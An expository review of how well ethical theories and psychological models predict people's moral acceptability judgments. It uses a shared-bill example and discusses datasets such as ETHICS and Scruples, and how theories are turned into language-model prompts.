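# Predicting human moral acceptability judgments: ethical theories compared with psychological models

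## What is predicted, and why a theory of right action might predict it

A moral acceptability judgment is a person's answer to the question of whether an action was morally acceptable, given as a label, such as "wrong", or a number on a scale. Some researchers have tried to predict these judgments from ethical theories, which are philosophers' accounts of which actions are right. Others have used psychological models of how people judge. Philosophers and psychologists developed these theories and models for different purposes, as a simple household example shows.

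Two people share a flat and split the internet bill equally. One of them goes away for three weeks. Is it acceptable for the other to ask her for her usual half when the $60 monthly bill arrives? Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) gave language models a one-sentence version of this case in *Rethinking Machine Ethics*.

### Three theories and one bill

Utilitarians judge the request by total welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* sets out the classic version, on which an act a is right if and only if its net good W(a), the good minus the bad summed over everyone it affects, is greater than W(b) for every other act b open to the agent. In the flat, the alternatives include asking for a share in proportion to the days she was home and asking for nothing. If $30 matters equally to both flatmates, moving it from one to the other leaves the total about the same, so the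 verdict depends on other facts, such as whether she is short of money that month or whether the two of them will go on sharing bills without a quarrel. Her preference not to pay does little to settle the verdict, since her displeasure is only one term in the sum. Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, a family of theories that all make rightness depend on consequences but disagree about which consequences count and how.

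According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), familiar versions of deontology hold that a choice is right because it conforms to a moral norm, and that some choices are forbidden however good their effects. The norms include duties, constraints on what one may do in pursuit of good ends, and permissions to do less than the most good possible. For the bill, a deontologist would ask what the flatmates agreed when they signed the contract. If she promised half of every bill, she owes half, even if releasing her would leave the pair slightly happier. He may not inflate the figure to get the money, but he may ask for what she owes him even if generosity would do more good.

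Virtue ethicists treat virtues and vices as basic, whereas the other theories define them through consequences or duties. A virtue is a settled disposition to notice, feel, choose and act in certain ways and for certain reasons. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, whose definition appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), counts an act as wrong when it expresses a vice, or equivalently when a person of practical wisdom would characteristically not do it. The request for $30 could come from fair-mindedness or from stinginess, depending on his reasons and perhaps on how he asks. According to the same entry, it would be reckless to attribute a virtue to someone based on a single act. This makes it hard to derive predictions from the theory, because a one-sentence test case usually describes a single act and omits the reasons.

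Utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics can all take account of consequences, rules and character traits. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, argue that the theories differ in their structure. A rule utilitarian, for instance, cares about rules as much as any deontologist does, but selects them by whether following them maximises utility. So the flatmate who thinks "we had an agreement" might be reasoning as a deontologist or as a rule utilitarian, and we can't tell which from his verdict alone.

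### What is right, what people judge, what a model outputs

A normative theory is an account of which actions are right, such as utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics. A descriptive model is a psychological or statistical account of how people actually judge, not of whether they judge well. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in a short primer in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* They also distinguish both from metaethics, which concerns the nature and origin of moral principles, and from applied ethics, which uses theories in practical domains.

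A language model's output is separate from both what people judge and what is right. Suppose a survey finds that 70 of 100 respondents call the request for $30 acceptable. Whether the request was right is still a matter for moral argument, which the survey can't settle. The model's output is a fact about one program, given one wording of the question. If the output is "acceptable", the model has matched the majority, but that doesn't show that the 70 are right, and a model that matched the 30 would not thereby have made a moral error. Zhou and colleagues read higher accuracy in their own scores as closer agreement with the people who labelled the cases, not as a direct sign of better moral judgment.

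When a theory of right action predicts people's verdicts well, the result is a finding about human psychology. If utilitarian calculations matched nine in ten verdicts, for example, we would learn that people's verdicts correlate closely with welfare, at least in the cases tested.

### Reasons to expect a fit, and reasons to doubt it

One reason a theory about what people ought to do might predict their moral judgments is that philosophers build such theories partly from those judgments. W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century British moral philosopher, tried to stay faithful to the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people, which he called "the data of ethics", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*. John Rawls developed a similar idea into a method called reflective equilibrium. A philosopher using it starts with considered judgments, which are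 made by someone reasonably well informed, calm, and with nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for principles that would account for these judgments, and revises the principles and judgments in light of each other until they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls this the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A theory developed this way has already been checked against many human judgments and revised to fit some of them.

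Deontologists and utilitarians both claim that their theories fit people's moral judgments. In the case called Transplant, a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Most people find this abominable. Deontologists can explain why directly, because the killing breaches a constraint. Some utilitarians accept the killing in the imagined circumstances, but most amend the theory, for example by counting a killing as worse than a death, or by assessing the general rule that would permit the surgeon to kill. Utilitarians can point to other cases that are harder for deontologists. Moderate deontologists often think it wrong to kill one person to save five but not to save a million, and they have trouble saying where the line falls, whereas a consequentialist can place it where the benefits outweigh the harms. Crisp and Chappell (2011), in *Utilitarianism*, describe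 an appeal to reflective belief or "intuition" as the most common argument for the theory, even though its main problems come from conflict with common-sense morality.

People also appeal to the considerations behind ethical theories in everyday arguments. Flatmates quarrelling about a bill might say that she can't afford it, that they had a deal, or that he is being petty. A theory could also fit people's judgments without anyone consciously applying it. Most utilitarians treat the principle of utility as a criterion of rightness, not a procedure for making decisions. The encyclopedia's entry on consequentialism compares it to the laws of physics, which govern the flight of a golf ball even though golfers don't calculate forces. The work of the utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare supports a stronger suggestion, that moral intuitions evolved to lead people to acts that maximise utility in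 likely circumstances. If so, people's quick judgments about ordinary cases should agree fairly well with what promotes welfare.

Philosophers, however, revise common judgments on purpose. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, argues in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) that a normative theory is not meant to explain our common intuitions, and that it might reject all of them and still be better than a rival that matched them. Suppose someone spends $100 on new shoes when the old pair would do and the money could save a life through a charity. Classic utilitarianism implies that the purchase is wrong, as is watching television on most evenings, and some utilitarians accept that most of what most people do is wrong. Applied literally, the theory would predict a judgment of "wrong" for nearly every harmless act in a survey, including the request for $30 if the asker means to spend it on himself. A researcher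 can soften the theory to avoid this, but then part of its fit to people's judgments comes from the softening.

There is also little reason to think that people have these theories in mind. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin doubt that people who act morally do so by applying general moral theories, and add that nobody designed those theories as empirical measures of moral reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reflective equilibrium notes that the public's views do not divide along the lines that separate Kantians from utilitarians. Some moral opinions may have a mainly historical explanation. Singer gives the examples of abortion, suicide and voluntary euthanasia, on which people may hold their views because Christianity dominated their society for nearly two thousand years.

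The judgments that shaped the theories also differ from those that researchers collect. Rawls allowed philosophers to discard judgments made with hesitation, but researchers' surveys include them. We should expect the theories to fit the survey answers only partly, with errors concentrated where a theory's defenders deliberately depart from common opinion.

### From "people disagree" to "the theory is false"

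If a theory predicts badly, it is tempting to conclude that the theory is wrong. Philosophers have long used a cousin of this inference, mostly against utilitarianism. One well-known example, from H. J. McCloskey, concerns a sheriff who could frame an innocent man and so prevent a mob from lynching half a dozen others. With the steps written out, the version that starts from survey data runs as follows:

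1. If theory T is true, then framing the man is right in this situation.
2. Most people judge that framing the man is wrong.
3. If most people judge an act of this kind wrong, then it is wrong, or probably so.
4. So framing the man is wrong, or probably so.
5. So T is false, or probably so.

Prediction studies bear only on premise 2. Premise 1 is a claim about what T implies, and utilitarians often contest it by pointing to effects that the story leaves out, such as the loss of trust in courts once the truth emerges, or by adopting rule utilitarianism. The moral conclusion depends on premise 3, but philosophers who argue from their own intuitions tend to skip it and assert step 4. Singer grants that this shorter argument works as long as nobody challenges the assertion, but points out that it doesn't establish the assertion or show what a sounder theory would look like.

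Those who treat intuitions as evidence defend a modest form of premise 3. In reflective equilibrium, a considered judgment carries some weight but can be revised, so a single conflict with one does not refute a theory. In narrow reflective equilibrium, the philosopher fits principles to her initial judgments with only minor changes. In wide reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from psychology and other fields, and she may abandon some of her initial judgments.

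Some philosophers would include the public's judgments about particular cases in the process of reflection, because those judgments are less likely than a philosopher's own to be products of the theory they are meant to test. Survey data would then have a place in moral argument, though philosophers could still reject them for good reason. Critics reply that coherence is easy to achieve. Richard Brandt objected that nobody had given a reason to think that a person's initial confidence in a moral claim corresponds to its credibility. Defenders answer that the justification comes from the whole process, not from its starting points.

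Singer attacks premise 3 by explaining intuitions away. Most people think it acceptable to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push a stranger off a footbridge to stop it. Following the psychologist Joshua Greene, Singer attributes the difference to emotion. He argues that our ancestors lived with violence at close quarters for a very long time but never with railway switches, so pushing someone provokes an alarm that throwing a switch does not. He sees no moral significance in the fact that one way of killing was possible a million years ago and the other was not. Singer acknowledges that this explanation does not prove utilitarianism, and he thinks further normative argument has to connect the psychology to a moral conclusion. He also holds that evolution explains duties of reciprocity, which presumably include much of what people feel about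 shared bills, and that explaining those duties does not justify them.

Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium can accommodate this, since a debunking explanation is one more background theory to weigh. Singer replies that a method that can accommodate the rejection of all our ordinary judgments is close to vacuous. T. M. Scanlon concedes much of this, but argues that under the method, no one may privilege or exclude a class of judgments before reflection begins. Sandberg (2011) also defends the method, in part by examining the one Singer follows in his book *Practical Ethics*. The dispute remains open, and no prediction score could settle it, because both sides can accept the same survey results. The reverse inference, from "people judge as T implies" to "T is true", needs a counterpart of premise 3 and is no safer.

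### How a theory enters a test

Much of the recent work uses language models. A language model is a program that has processed a very large amount of text and can continue any text a user supplies (the prompt), one fragment of a word at a time. Developers train most of these models further to follow instructions. A researcher can give a model a description of the request for $30, ask whether the request was acceptable, and compare the model's answer with the answers people gave.

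Users can also ask for a step-by-step analysis before the answer, often just by adding "Let's think step by step". Because each new fragment depends on the text so far, an analysis written before the verdict can change it, while reasons written afterward cannot. Samway and colleagues treat the two orders as separate conditions partly for this reason. Even an analysis that comes first may not accurately describe what produced the answer. Developers have since trained some models to deliberate before every reply, which complicates comparison with older work because these models may analyze a question even when it doesn't ask for analysis.

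Researchers can test a theory by including it in a language model's prompt. A plain prompt contains only the case and the question, while a theory-guided prompt also instructs the model to analyse the case using a named theory before giving a verdict. The researchers then check whether the added instruction brings the model's verdicts closer to people's. The result depends on the theory, what the model has learned about it, and how the researchers word the instruction.

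The other way in is through measured variables. People, or a model, score each case on quantities that matter to the theories, such as how good the outcome was, whether the act broke a duty, and what it suggests about the agent's character. These are intermediate variables, and a formula turns them into a predicted rating. In the simplest version,

predicted rating = b₀ + b₁ × outcome + b₂ × duty + b₃ × character,

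where the researcher chooses the weights b₀ to b₃ so that the predictions come as close as possible to ratings that people have already given. The Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model, a psychological account, likewise predicts judgments from evaluations of the agent's character, the act and the outcome. A formula of this kind can express a normative theory as a hypothesis about people. If they judged strictly as classic utilitarianism prescribes, and if the outcome score really captured total welfare compared with the alternatives, then b₂ and b₃ would be zero: knowing that the flatmates had an agreement, or that he is a miser, would add nothing to the prediction.

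## Choosing the human judgments to predict

A researcher who wants to know which theory best predicts people's judgments must first decide which judgments to use. Studies with language models often take them from other researchers' datasets. Four of these datasets (ETHICS, Social-Chem-101, Scruples and UniMoral) differ in their cases, the question people answered and who answered it.

### Four datasets

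*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 English examples in five parts. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, wrote most of the examples. For the justice part (about 27,000 examples), they wrote good and bad reasons for treating someone differently from usual, and claims of the form "X deserves Y because of Z". For the deontology part (25,000), they wrote excuses for not doing what someone had asked, and duties that might come with a role such as teacher. The virtue part (38,000) pairs short scenes with character traits that the person in the scene may or may not display. The utilitarianism part has 23,000 pairs of situations, which workers ranked by how pleasant each would be for the person in it.

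The commonsense part is the only one in which people judged whether someone had acted wrongly. It contains about 10,000 one- or two-sentence cases written by Mechanical Turk workers and 11,000 longer ones from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong.

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) introduced Social-Chem-101, a dataset built from 104,000 one-line situations taken from two Reddit forums, the advice column Dear Abby and a corpus of everyday stories. Workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb inspired by the situations, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Workers then recorded each rule's verdict on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". The researchers asked them to transcribe the verdict even if they disagreed with it, so these ratings are not the workers' own moral judgments. Workers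 separately estimated what share of people would agree with each rule.

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) contains 32,766 anecdotes from r/AmItheAsshole and 626,714 verdicts from the comments, with a median of eight per anecdote. Commenters could blame the author, the other person, everybody or nobody, or ask for more information. In one anecdote, the author shuts the door on a salesman before the salesman can speak, and all seven commenters blame the salesman. The dataset also has 10,000 pairs of briefly described actions, and Mechanical Turk workers picked the less ethical action in each pair.

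Kumar and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, presented UniMoral, a set of 488 dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They used a language model to write 288 of the dilemmas as variations on 16 from psychology, including Transplant, and adapted the other 200 from Reddit. For each dilemma, three people per language, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, chose which of two actions they would take. That makes 1,464 answers per language and 8,784 in total. The paper's appendix gives the same total, but the main text gives 5,256, which doesn't match the counts per language.

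UniMoral is unusual because some annotators also reported the ethical principle behind their choice. For 194 of the dilemmas, they rated from 1 to 5 how well the chosen action fitted each of four descriptions: following rules, doing good for the majority, respecting people's rights and acting with good character. Kumar and Jurgens match these to deontology, utilitarianism, rights-based ethics and virtue ethics. For the other 294 dilemmas, annotators gave only their choice. Annotators gave the ratings after choosing, so the ratings may record how they justified a decision they had reached in some other way. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), the three people who judged each case also recorded their moral grounds.

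### How each choice can change the winner

The shared internet bill, with some invented numbers, shows how much these decisions matter. Suppose the flatmates agreed to split every bill, she has since lost her job, and he asks for her $30 anyway. A "promise predictor" is based only on whether the request fits the agreement, and predicts an acceptability rating of 9 out of 10. A "welfare predictor" is based only on the effects on the two of them, and predicts a 4. Ten people rate the request 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 9.

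A case helps us choose between the two predictors only if their predictions differ. If she had kept her job, both would probably call the request acceptable. If she had spent the three weeks in hospital, people's ratings might drop far enough to favour the welfare predictor. Sacrificial dilemmas such as Transplant set the good of several people against a constraint on killing, so they separate the theories sharply, but only on that one conflict. Everyday cases cover far more of life but separate the theories less often. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out ambiguous dilemmas and divisive topics such as mercy killing. Real anecdotes contain more of the messy detail that people respond to, but the storyteller decides which details to include, so we don't hear the salesman's side.

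The choice of question can affect which predictor does better. People can think that he had every right to ask and also that a kinder man would have let it go. In that case, "Was it acceptable to ask?" would favour the promise predictor, while "Should he have let her off?" would favour the welfare predictor. Answers to a question about blame also depend on what he knew, since people might excuse him if she had kept the job loss secret.

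It also matters whether people answer for themselves or for society. UniMoral's annotators said what they would do, whereas Social-Chem-101's workers estimated what others think. Forbes and colleagues also asked these workers how much cultural pressure people feel about each act. The workers reported strong pressure about some acts even though they judged them morally neutral, and no pressure about some acts they judged good or bad.

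The choice of scale can change which predictor does better, even when people's judgments stay the same. On a yes/no scale that counts 6 and above as acceptable, six of the ten people accept the request, so the promise predictor is right and the welfare predictor is wrong. If the researcher uses three labels, with 1 to 4 as "wrong", 5 and 6 as "in between" and 7 to 10 as "acceptable", the most common answer is "in between", and both predictors miss it. On the full scale, the average rating is 5.8, and the welfare predictor is closer, with an error of 1.8 points compared with 3.2 for the promise predictor.

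**Which people, and how many.** Ten people who had recently lost their jobs might rate the request lower. Even with the right population, a small sample can reverse the result. If 60% of the population finds the request acceptable, the chance that a majority of three random raters finds it unacceptable is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 0.35.

With three raters per case, as in UniMoral, the label for a case like this would differ from the wider population's judgment about a third of the time.

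### Majority labels and distributions

When people disagree about a case, researchers can drop it, keep only the majority's answer or keep the whole distribution of answers. In the justice, deontology and commonsense parts of ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues had five workers relabel each example and kept it only if at least four agreed. The request for $30, with its 60/40 split, would fail that test about 58% of the time. For the Reddit cases they required at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset with the same categories, also leaves out split cases.

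These filters make the labels more reliable, but they probably also remove many of the cases in which keeping a promise conflicts with someone's welfare. Those cases would best distinguish between the theories.

Keeping only the majority label retains such cases but treats a 60/40 split like a unanimous verdict. The alternative is to predict the shares themselves. A common score for this is cross-entropy,

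−Σ sₖ ln pₖ,

where sₖ is the share of people who gave answer k, pₖ is the predicted share, and lower is better. Suppose the promise predictor expects 95% of people to accept the request and the welfare predictor expects 45%. The promise predictor picks the right majority but scores 1.23, while the welfare predictor picks the wrong one and scores 0.72. A perfect forecast of 60% would still score 0.67, because disagreement among people sets a limit, the noise ceiling, on how well any predictor can do.

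Lourie and colleagues argue that models should predict distributions of judgments because many real situations are naturally divisive. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, once on majority labels and once on vote shares. Training on the shares lowered its cross-entropy from 1.043 to 1.027 on the anecdotes and from 0.578 to 0.570 on the paired actions. The gains are small, but they suggest that the minority votes carry some information.

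Rating scales can preserve disagreement too. *MM-SCALE* (2026) had annotators use a 1-to-5 scale to rate actions described alongside a picture. It kept the cases with widely spread ratings and reported the standard deviation, which averaged 0.68 points.

Researchers who reuse a dataset can undo its makers' choices. Zhou and colleagues tested their theory-guided prompts on only the Social-Chem-101 entries in the morality category with estimated agreement above 75%, and merged the five verdicts into "wrong" and "not wrong". The agreement figures are workers' guesses, so this filter selects acts that a worker expected people to agree about. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reduces UniMoral to 194 majority choices per language.

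### Testing a theory on cases written for it

Four of the five parts of ETHICS are named after a theory or a moral idea, so they might look like the natural place to compare theories. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4 200 cases from each of three parts in the second half of 2023, with a plain prompt and with prompts based on different theories. The percentages of answers that matched the dataset's labels were:

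| Prompt | Justice cases | Deontology cases | Utilitarianism cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77.0 | 59.0 | 64.5 |
| Justice | 81.5 | 77.0 | 73.0 |
| Deontology | 77.0 | 88.5 | 71.5 |
| Utilitarianism | 75.0 | 71.5 | 82.0 |

Each theory does best on the cases written for it. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 can understand and follow the theories, which is reasonable. But it is very little evidence about which theory best predicts human judgment, because the test is circular. For each theory, Hendrycks and colleagues picked a feature that the theory emphasises, and workers wrote cases in which that feature settles the label. The theory-guided prompt is an instruction to look for the same feature, so it would score well even if people hardly ever relied on that feature in ordinary life.

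The overlap extends to the wording. The workers ranked situations by pleasantness "for the person in the scenario", and the utilitarian prompt instructs GPT-4 to analyse the pleasantness of the result "to the person in the scenario". The final question for those cases is which scenario is more pleasant, not which is more morally acceptable. The justice prompt likewise names impartiality and desert, the two ideas the justice cases were built around.

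Testing every theory on cases that nobody wrote to illustrate any of them avoids this problem. When Zhou and colleagues did this with the commonsense part of ETHICS and with Social-Chem-101, a different prompt did best on each dataset. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) reports a similar test with models each based on a separate theory, and all the models predicted commonsense judgments better than chance. It also argues that a model faithful to its theory should not match common sense perfectly.

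### Does ETHICS represent the theories it names?

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin argue that the cases in ETHICS do not measure adherence to utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics. One of their examples is that ETHICS uses pleasantness to stand for utilitarianism. Only hedonists hold that well-being consists entirely of pleasure and the absence of pain, and many utilitarians reject hedonism.

The task also departs from utilitarian theory because the workers ranked situations by how good they were for one person, not for everyone affected. In a pair that Zhou and colleagues discuss, the narrator plays cribbage with his elder brother, and either the narrator or the brother wins. The dataset labels the narrator's win as the better outcome, but a utilitarian who gives both brothers equal weight has no reason to agree. GPT-4 with the utilitarian prompt often did not choose between the outcomes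 in such cases. Zhou and colleagues attributed 78% of the mismatches they examined in this part to unsuitable labels.

Their other main example is the deontology part, where a model must judge whether an excuse or a duty is reasonable. As with the flatmates' agreement, a rule utilitarian could give the same answers as a deontologist. A model could therefore get every case right without favouring deontology over its rivals.

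Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, who both trained as philosophers, also relabelled 100 random examples from each of the three parts. They disagreed with the workers on 19% of the utilitarianism pairs, and thought 17% of those pairs and 8% of the deontology cases were missing context. A further 18% of the deontology cases could be answered just by knowing what is physically possible.

These percentages come from small samples and two readers, and they matter less for prediction than the conceptual objection does. If the aim is to predict what ordinary people say, the workers' label isn't wrong just because a philosopher disagrees with it. But if the deontology cases don't distinguish deontology from rule utilitarianism, a high score on them isn't evidence for deontology, even if the labels are good.

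Hendrycks and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but their original paper contains the beginnings of one. They say they aim to test knowledge of the morally relevant factors that each theory emphasises, which is more modest than testing the theories. They justify the focus on pleasantness by saying that pleasure and pain have an especially strong influence on well-being, and they say that their deontology cases concentrate on special obligations, which arise from things like roles and prior commitments. On this reading, ETHICS is a test of moral knowledge with misleading theory labels. It would then be useful for some purposes, but still a poor dataset for ranking theories.

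### Whose judgments these are

Most of the judgments come from English speakers in a few rich countries. The ETHICS workers lived in the United States, Canada and Britain. Hendrycks and colleagues also asked English-speaking workers in India to relabel the short commonsense cases in the test set. The majority answers matched the original labels 93.9% of the time, and the researchers suspect that many of the mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms. Because the cases had already passed a filter for agreement among the original workers, this figure doesn't show how far the two groups would agree on contested cases.

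Social-Chem-101 relies on 137 workers, of whom 89% identified as white and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States. Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers annotate each of 400 rules to test whether workers' backgrounds affected their annotations. Women and people in more urban areas tended to expect more people to agree with a given verdict, so the choice of workers slightly affects which verdicts pass the 75% agreement cut-off that Zhou and colleagues applied.

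Much less is known about the Reddit voters. Scruples records what commenters decided but not their age or country, and people who choose to read and judge strangers' quarrels may judge differently from other people. For Scruples, Lourie and colleagues counted the people who posted a verdict in direct reply to the story. For ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues added up the upvotes on comments containing a verdict, so a single popular comment can dominate the count.

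UniMoral has the widest reach, with up to 113 participants per language, and includes questionnaires on each person's moral and cultural values. On average, Spanish speakers leaned more towards utilitarian reasons and Russian speakers towards rules, while every group rated good character highly. Kumar and Jurgens suggest that cultural differences may explain this. Translation may also have played a part, since they wrote the dilemmas in English, machine-translated them and then checked the translations by hand. *One Model, Many Morals* cautions against treating a language as a stand-in for a culture.

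### Which datasets suit a comparison of theories

The commonsense part of ETHICS comes closest to a plain moral acceptability judgment. But its cases are clear-cut, so any sensible theory should predict most of the judgments correctly, and small differences in score may reflect a handful of oddly worded examples. The dataset has been public since 2020, so a model may have seen the answers in training (test-set leakage). The parts named after theories are better suited to testing whether a model can apply a theory when asked.

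Scruples is the better choice for contested conduct, provided the researcher uses only anecdotes with many votes. When votes are evenly split, the standard error of the share is about 18 percentage points with eight votes and 5 with 100. Voters judge who was in the wrong, which is close to judging moral acceptability but not identical, since they can answer "everybody" or "nobody". Social-Chem-101 covers a huge range of everyday norms, and is better suited to studying which rules people recognise than how they judge particular acts.

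UniMoral is the only one of the four that lets a researcher compare people's choices with the principles they say they followed. But a person can choose one action while finding both actions acceptable or both wrong, so the choices can't be treated directly as acceptability judgments.

A dataset designed for this comparison would use cases on which the theories disagree, described without giving away the answer. Researchers would ask participants directly whether the act was acceptable and keep dozens of answers to each question. Some smaller collections partly meet these requirements, such as the 300-scenario COMETH survey and the short stories for the ADC model, which vary the agent's character, the act and the outcome separately.

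## Turning an ethical theory into a prompt

After choosing the cases, a researcher has to turn each theory into an instruction that a language model can follow. The instruction is an operationalisation, a concrete stand-in for the theory. A badly worded instruction can make a theory look like a worse predictor of people's judgments than it is.

### One template, three theories

Zhou and colleagues built each theory-guided prompt from three parts. The first is the case, followed by "Let's think step by step". The second is the theory instruction, with a reminder to be brief. The third is the verdict question, which is usually whether the scenario is in line with morality, considering the analysis (0 for yes, 1 for no). They left the second part out of the plain prompt.

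Removing the instruction to analyze a case using a theory removes both the theory and the written analysis. If the model does better with the instruction, the theory may have helped, or the model may have benefited simply from writing an analysis before answering. A third prompt that requests an analysis but names no theory would separate these explanations. Zhou and colleagues print two sample answers from such a prompt, but no scores.

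In paraphrase, the three theory instructions are:

- **Justice:** analyse the scenario by the requirements of justice, namely impartiality and desert (what people deserve).
- **Deontology:** analyse whether the action or statement breaks the duties or constraints that come with the request or role in the scenario.
- **Utilitarianism:** analyse how pleasant the result of the action is for the person in the scenario.

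The utilitarian instruction departs furthest from its theory because it covers one person and one option instead of everyone affected and every alternative. With the flatmates' internet bill, it is also unclear which person the instruction means. The request looks fine if it means the man who asks, since getting $30 is pleasant, but wrong if it means the flatmate who was away, since paying is unpleasant. In the example that Zhou and colleagues print, the model's answer matched the second reading, that the request was wrong.

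Leaving out the other people is odd, because in an appendix Zhou and colleagues adopt the view that the better outcome is the one with more total well-being, and that everyone's happiness counts equally. The narrower wording also affects another of their examples, in which someone says they needn't be at band practice because they play the trumpet in the band. The model labelled this excuse unreasonable when guided by deontology, but reasonable when guided by utilitarianism, since skipping practice would mean free time and less stress. The utilitarian reasoning left out the rest of the band, who would have to rehearse without a trumpet.

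The deontological instruction is closer to its theory, but it covers only special obligations, not general duties such as not lying. It also includes no way to resolve conflicts between duties, which is where deontologists disagree most with one another. Nobody makes a promise in the one-sentence internet bill case, so the model had to supply a duty. It used a shared responsibility for common costs and approved the request.

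Justice isn't really a rival to the other two, since every theory of right action has to account for fairness. Many everyday cases also don't involve justice. One of the paper's example prompts applies impartiality and desert to a person who spent five hours working on important documents. A good justice prompt would allow the answer that justice doesn't settle the matter.

A prompt can explain a theory carefully and still fail to get that theory's verdict if it asks the wrong question. If asked whether something is "in line with morality", the model may give its overall view, which may differ from what the theory implies. For the deontology cases, Zhou and colleagues asked whether most people would believe the excuse or task reasonable, which a model could answer without using deontology. Analyzing a case through a theory can also lead the model to answer a different question from the one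 asked. In one pair of scenarios, the narrator either uses a stint as cameraman on a ghost-hunting show to get a job at CNN, or has fun listening to a friend's theories. Asked which was more pleasant, the model guided by deontology picked the second, because the CV might have exaggerated the experience. To learn what a theory predicts, it is safer to ask whether the act was acceptable according to that theory.

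### What a virtue prompt would have to ask

Zhou and colleagues list virtue among the prominent normative theories but wrote no prompt for it. A one-line version in the style of the others might be "analyse whether the action shows good character". The model would then judge the person's character, which doesn't determine whether a particular action is acceptable. A stingy man can make a fair request, for example. The model would also have to infer a trait from a single act.

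A better prompt would build on Zagzebski's person of practical wisdom and put these questions to the model in order:

1. What does the case reveal about the agent's reasons, feelings and manner, and what does it leave open?
2. Which virtues does the situation call for, and what would too much or too little of each look like here?
3. Would a person of practical wisdom, knowing what the agent knew, characteristically act this way in these circumstances?
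4. According to virtue ethics, then, was the act acceptable, or does the answer depend on a missing fact?

For the bill, the virtues are presumably fairness and generosity. A friendly reminder a few days after she gets back would probably pass the third question, but a demand slid under her door on the night she comes home from a funeral would not. The one-sentence case is consistent with both, so the answer to the fourth question depends on details the case leaves out.

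Researchers then have to decide how to handle an answer of "it depends". They could score it as the midpoint of the scale, or have the model fill in the missing facts several ways and average the verdicts. Forcing a yes or no is simpler, but the answer may reflect the model's guess about the person's motives more than it reflects virtue ethics.

### Longer definitions and mixed prompts

*MOREBENCH* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, uses a fuller instruction. Its 150 theory cases cover five theories: act utilitarianism, Kantian deontology, Aristotelian virtue ethics and two theories that ground morality in agreement. The model receives a case along with the name and definition of a theory, and must use that theory to reason and decide. Fifty-three people with degrees or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote the criteria for grading the models' reasoning. For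 the theory cases, they used the same definitions as the models.

The definition of utilitarianism is about 160 words long, compared with 15 for the instruction in Zhou and colleagues. It repairs both omissions by having the model identify the available actions, estimate the effects of each on everyone, give each person's interests the same weight and choose the action that does the most good overall. The virtue definition describes virtues as stable dispositions that include perceiving and feeling appropriately, and has the model consider what a truly virtuous person would do in the circumstances.

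Much of the improvement comes from specifying a version of each theory. If a prompt says only "deontology", the model could apply Kant's theory, Ross's or another. Under the Kantian definition, people may act only on principles they could consistently decide everyone should act on, and may never treat others merely as means. The definition of contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, instructs the model to weigh the strongest complaint any one person could make, and not to add up small benefits across many people. The definitions are still imprecise in places. For example, the utilitarian one names Jeremy Bentham but lets well-being mean happiness, satisfied preferences or met needs, although Bentham was concerned with pleasure and pain.

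A faithful definition also produces the theory's unpopular verdicts, such as the one on spending evenings watching television. Softening the wording to avoid them would change the theory being tested.

*Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, 2025) always pairs an ethical theory with a system of values. It combines eight theories, including the three main ones and care ethics (which centres on empathy and responsibilities within relationships), with four value systems, making 32 pairings. Two of the value systems are moral foundations theory, a psychological account of the domains of moral intuition, and Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic human values. The model analyses the case by the values, then by the theory, before deciding.

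Chakraborty and colleagues pair values with theories because, in their view, values supply motivation and theories supply structure, so a prompt with only one of them risks being too abstract or too rigid. Pairing them may be a sensible way to improve a model's answers, but it makes theories harder to compare. Moral foundations theory is a descriptive model, so a prompt that joins it to deontology mixes the two kinds of account being compared. If the combined prompt predicts people's judgments well, we can't tell which part is responsible. Chakraborty and colleagues also included a prompt that asks for reasons without any values or theory, a control that the template above lacks.

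In the published examples from UniMoral, the prompts also included a self-description by the person whose choice the model had to predict. One person described themselves as "simply a people pleaser", and the model's analysis relied on that description throughout. A correct prediction in these examples could come from the values, the theory or the self-description.

### Does the model apply the theory it is given?

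When a model is prompted to apply an ethical theory, its agreement with people is evidence about the theory only if the model did apply it. Otherwise, a low score might be due to the model's mistakes, and a high score might come from answers it would have given without the theory. Researchers therefore need to check that the model applied the theory before comparing its answers with human judgments.

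The cross-test on ETHICS by Zhou and colleagues, in which each theory did best on its own cases, is a version of this check. GPT-4 averaged 66.8% across the three sets of cases with the plain prompt and between 76.2% and 79.3% with the three theories. The paper reports the 79.3% for deontology, but its own scores average 79.0%. GPT-4 caught only 36% of the excuses and tasks labelled unreasonable when given the plain prompt. With the deontological prompt, it caught 79% and never flagged a reasonable one.

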